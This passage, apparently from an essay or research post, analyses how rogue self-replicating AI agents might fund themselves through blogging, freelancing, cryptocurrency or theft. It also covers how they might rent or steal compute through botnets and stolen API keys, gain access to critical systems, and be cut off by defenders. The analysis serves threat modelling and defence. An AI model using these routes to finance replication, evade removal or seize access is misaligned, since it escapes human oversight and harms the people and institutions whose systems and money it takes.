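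### What copies could earn

A replicator that can't steal enough computing power might pay for it. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines whether an AI system could support itself financially. Its expected income has to cover the cost of running the model, using outside tools, renting servers, making payments and retrying failed work, or it eventually loses its computing power. Crawley and Tanaka count a copy that exhausts its budget as lost, like one that a defender shuts down, so a shortage of money raises the loss rate, μ.

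There is little published evidence on income. Qu and colleagues cite an agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model, MiniMax M2.5, that can cost as little as about $1 an hour to run in some configurations. These figures come from different systems, but together they suggest that an agent's profit margin could be narrow. An agent that earned $200 a week and ran around the clock at $1 an hour would have $32 left, before paying for anything else. It would need more than five weeks to save enough to run a second copy for one week. A thousand copies would also compete for the same readers.

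Freelance work is another possible source of income. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test based on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent succeeded only 2.5% of the time. That result is too old to show what agents could earn now, and the test doesn't measure profit. An agent that relied on a model that can't be downloaded would have to pay for access or steal it. It would also have to find clients and get paid without a legal identity.

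Cryptocurrency makes the lack of an identity less of an obstacle, because whoever has the secret key to a wallet controls the money in it. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that being able to acquire cryptocurrency is almost the same as being able to acquire resources, because it is easy to exchange for goods and services. Qu and colleagues note that some AI services already accept cryptocurrency payments and that cloud companies are starting to. Still, a provider can stop an agent by closing its account, however much money the agent has.

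AI copies might make more money from crime than from work such as blogging. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that North Korea has taken billions of dollars through hacking and cryptocurrency theft. It argues that an advanced AI system might do the same and spend the money on more copies in scattered data centres and on more ambitious projects. North Korea's example shows that a determined group can steal on this scale for years. But its hackers work for a government that protects them from foreign police, which AI copies would not have. The thefts also haven't given North Korea control of any other country, so billions of dollars don't amount to catastrophic power without a way to use them.

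### From income to a workforce

METR suggested in 2024 that rogue copies might grow until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. This is the strongest argument that growth could give the copies serious power, because their work would earn money to rent more computing power, which would let them do more work.

To estimate how much money such a workforce would need at 2026 prices, we assume that an hour of an agent's time is worth as much as an hour of a skilled person's, and that a person works 2,000 hours a year. The table shows how many people's work a population could buy at about the lowest price that Qu and colleagues cite, and at ten times that price.

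| Yearly spending on computing | Human equivalents at $1 per agent-hour | Human equivalents at $10 per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1,000 | 100 |
| $100 million | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| $2 billion | 1 million | 100,000 |

So the amount of money required isn't absurd. A moderately successful fraud operation could pay for a thousand human equivalents, and a population of copies that stole about as much every year as North Korea has stolen in total might pay for a million.

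The hardware is harder to get. A million human equivalents means about 228,000 agents running around the clock, which would need about 23,000 H100 chips, assuming again that each chip can serve ten agents at once. At Anthropic's ratio of two million household devices to 40 chips, matching that would take more than a billion hacked devices. A thousand human equivalents would need only about 23 chips, or 1.1 million devices, roughly half the size of Kimwolf. Judged on computing power alone, a large botnet could therefore support the lower end of METR's range, but the upper end would almost certainly require data centres. A customer renting 23,000 chips would be hard to overlook, but it could split its orders among many providers.

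The most doubtful assumption is that an agent's hour is worth a person's. Zhou and Freeman found that models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps of replication but made mistakes when they had to combine them. Running a thousand human equivalents on household devices would require much better small models. The price of renting chips could also rise, because if agents could do an hour of skilled work for $1, ordinary businesses would want the same chips and the copies would have to outbid them. The right-hand column of the table may then be more realistic.

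In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet*. A swarm that succeeded could have the billion devices in the calculation above. But it would also control equipment that banks, hospitals and governments use to communicate, and it could do more harm through that access than through all the work its copies did on the stolen chips.

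### Why access can matter more than numbers

Access means being able to use a system that other people depend on or trust. Access to many systems doesn't add up the way computing power does. Copies with one engineer's password might be able to open a circuit breaker at a power station, which they can't do with a million passwords to television boxes.

The same break-in can also be worth very different amounts to different intruders, so valuing a server by its computing power can miss most of the danger. Crawley and Tanaka cite cryptojacking, in which hackers use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency, as a precedent for agents that steal computing power. To a cryptojacker, a hospital's server is worth only the coins it can mine. An extortionist could demand far more for returning the hospital's records, and someone who wanted to hurt patients could alter them.

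Spies already seek access by hijacking small numbers of devices. Stanciuc mentions a Chinese state-linked network that took control of 1,500 routers and other devices earlier in 2026, reportedly for reconnaissance. Kimwolf was more than a thousand times as large, but a router can reveal who is communicating with whom and offer a way into the network behind it, which a television box usually can't.

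Stolen credentials can provide both access and computing power. The security company GajShield describes how attackers stole an API key from METR and used up AI credits worth about 600,000, presumably in US dollars. An API key is a password that lets software use a paid AI service. At $1 an hour per agent, those credits would run a thousand agents for 25 days. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the computing power of a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million hacked devices, is worth about $1 million a year. The stolen key was therefore worth about seven months of such a botnet's computing, and a key like this can also give access to models far too large to run on those devices.

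A population of copies can exchange one resource for another. It can spend money on computing power, use that to look for passwords, and use the passwords to steal more money. But each exchange can fail. A copy with money may not find anyone willing to sell it what it needs, and a copy inside a power company's network may not understand the control software.

### Taking resources away

Owners and authorities can reduce a population's power without finding every copy. The company that issued a stolen key can cancel it, which stops every copy that relies on it. Spending limits also help. If METR's key had been limited to $1,000 a day, thieves who used it for ten days could have taken at most $10,000. GajShield argues that even temporary, experimental applications need proper login checks if they hold such keys.

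A model that spreads between household devices has to send large files between machines that don't normally communicate. According to Stanciuc, Anthropic's researchers expect each copy to take a day or more and think internet providers could detect the transfers and quarantine infected customers. Zhou and Freeman note that a worm could download its model again from a public website instead of sending it between devices. The website could then limit unusual downloads, but copies that already had the model could still pass it on.

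Some of these measures affect effective labour more than R. If a provider slows the connections between infected homes so that split models run at a quarter of their usual speed, the number of copies stays the same, but they do only a quarter as much work. If they spread by installing software that is already on each device, their R might hardly change. Conversely, if owners replace their television boxes with faster ones that have the same security flaw, the copies can do more work without increasing in number.

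Money is harder to cut off. Qu and colleagues point out that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the network's own rules. They also describe an arrangement in which all copies share one wallet with the developer who released them. This gives the developer an income, and it means that if police arrest the developer and obtain the key, they can empty the wallet and leave every copy without funds. Copies with separate wallets would avoid this weakness, but the developer would have less to gain from releasing them.

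Protecting access to equipment takes different work from removing copies. A power company, for example, can keep its control equipment off its office network, so that a stolen office password doesn't give access to a circuit breaker. This might not remove any copies, but it would prevent some of the worst things they could do.

### When growth turns into power

Qu and colleagues give two conditions for a population that pays its own way to last: income has to cover costs, and new copies have to appear faster than defenders remove old ones. The two are connected, because a copy has to survive long enough to save up for a successor. If a copy makes a surplus of s dollars per day, lives for T days on average and needs c dollars to start a successor, then

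R = sT/c.

Copies of the agent that earned $32 a week more than it cost to run could all make a profit and still die out. If a new copy needs $168, enough for its first week, and each copy survives for ten days, the median time that companies take to notice an intrusion, R is only about 0.27. To bring R up to one, each copy would have to earn about $286 a week, or 70% more than its running costs. If defenders removed copies after two days, each copy would have to earn about 4.5 times its running costs.

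Even a population that passes this test needs hardware that can run strong models. Without it, replication only produces more copies that write blog posts or send scam messages. If strong models are available, the copies may gain more by renting better hardware than by multiplying. A thousand copies that each made a weekly surplus of $168 could double their number every week, or keep their number constant and spend $168,000 a week on running a more capable model. A population that chose the second option would have an R of about one but could become more dangerous than one that kept doubling.

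A growing population of copies is therefore most likely to gain power when its income comfortably exceeds its costs, it can get hardware that runs strong models, and defenders are slow to remove it. A botnet of television boxes may be hard to remove, but its hardware can't run a strong model. Copies that use a stolen key may have an excellent model, but they lose it when someone cancels the key. An open-weight model that matched the best models of late 2026 and ran on ordinary office computers would make it much easier to meet all three conditions at once.

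Copies that already have access to critical systems, like the 200 strong copies in the earlier example, don't need any of this.
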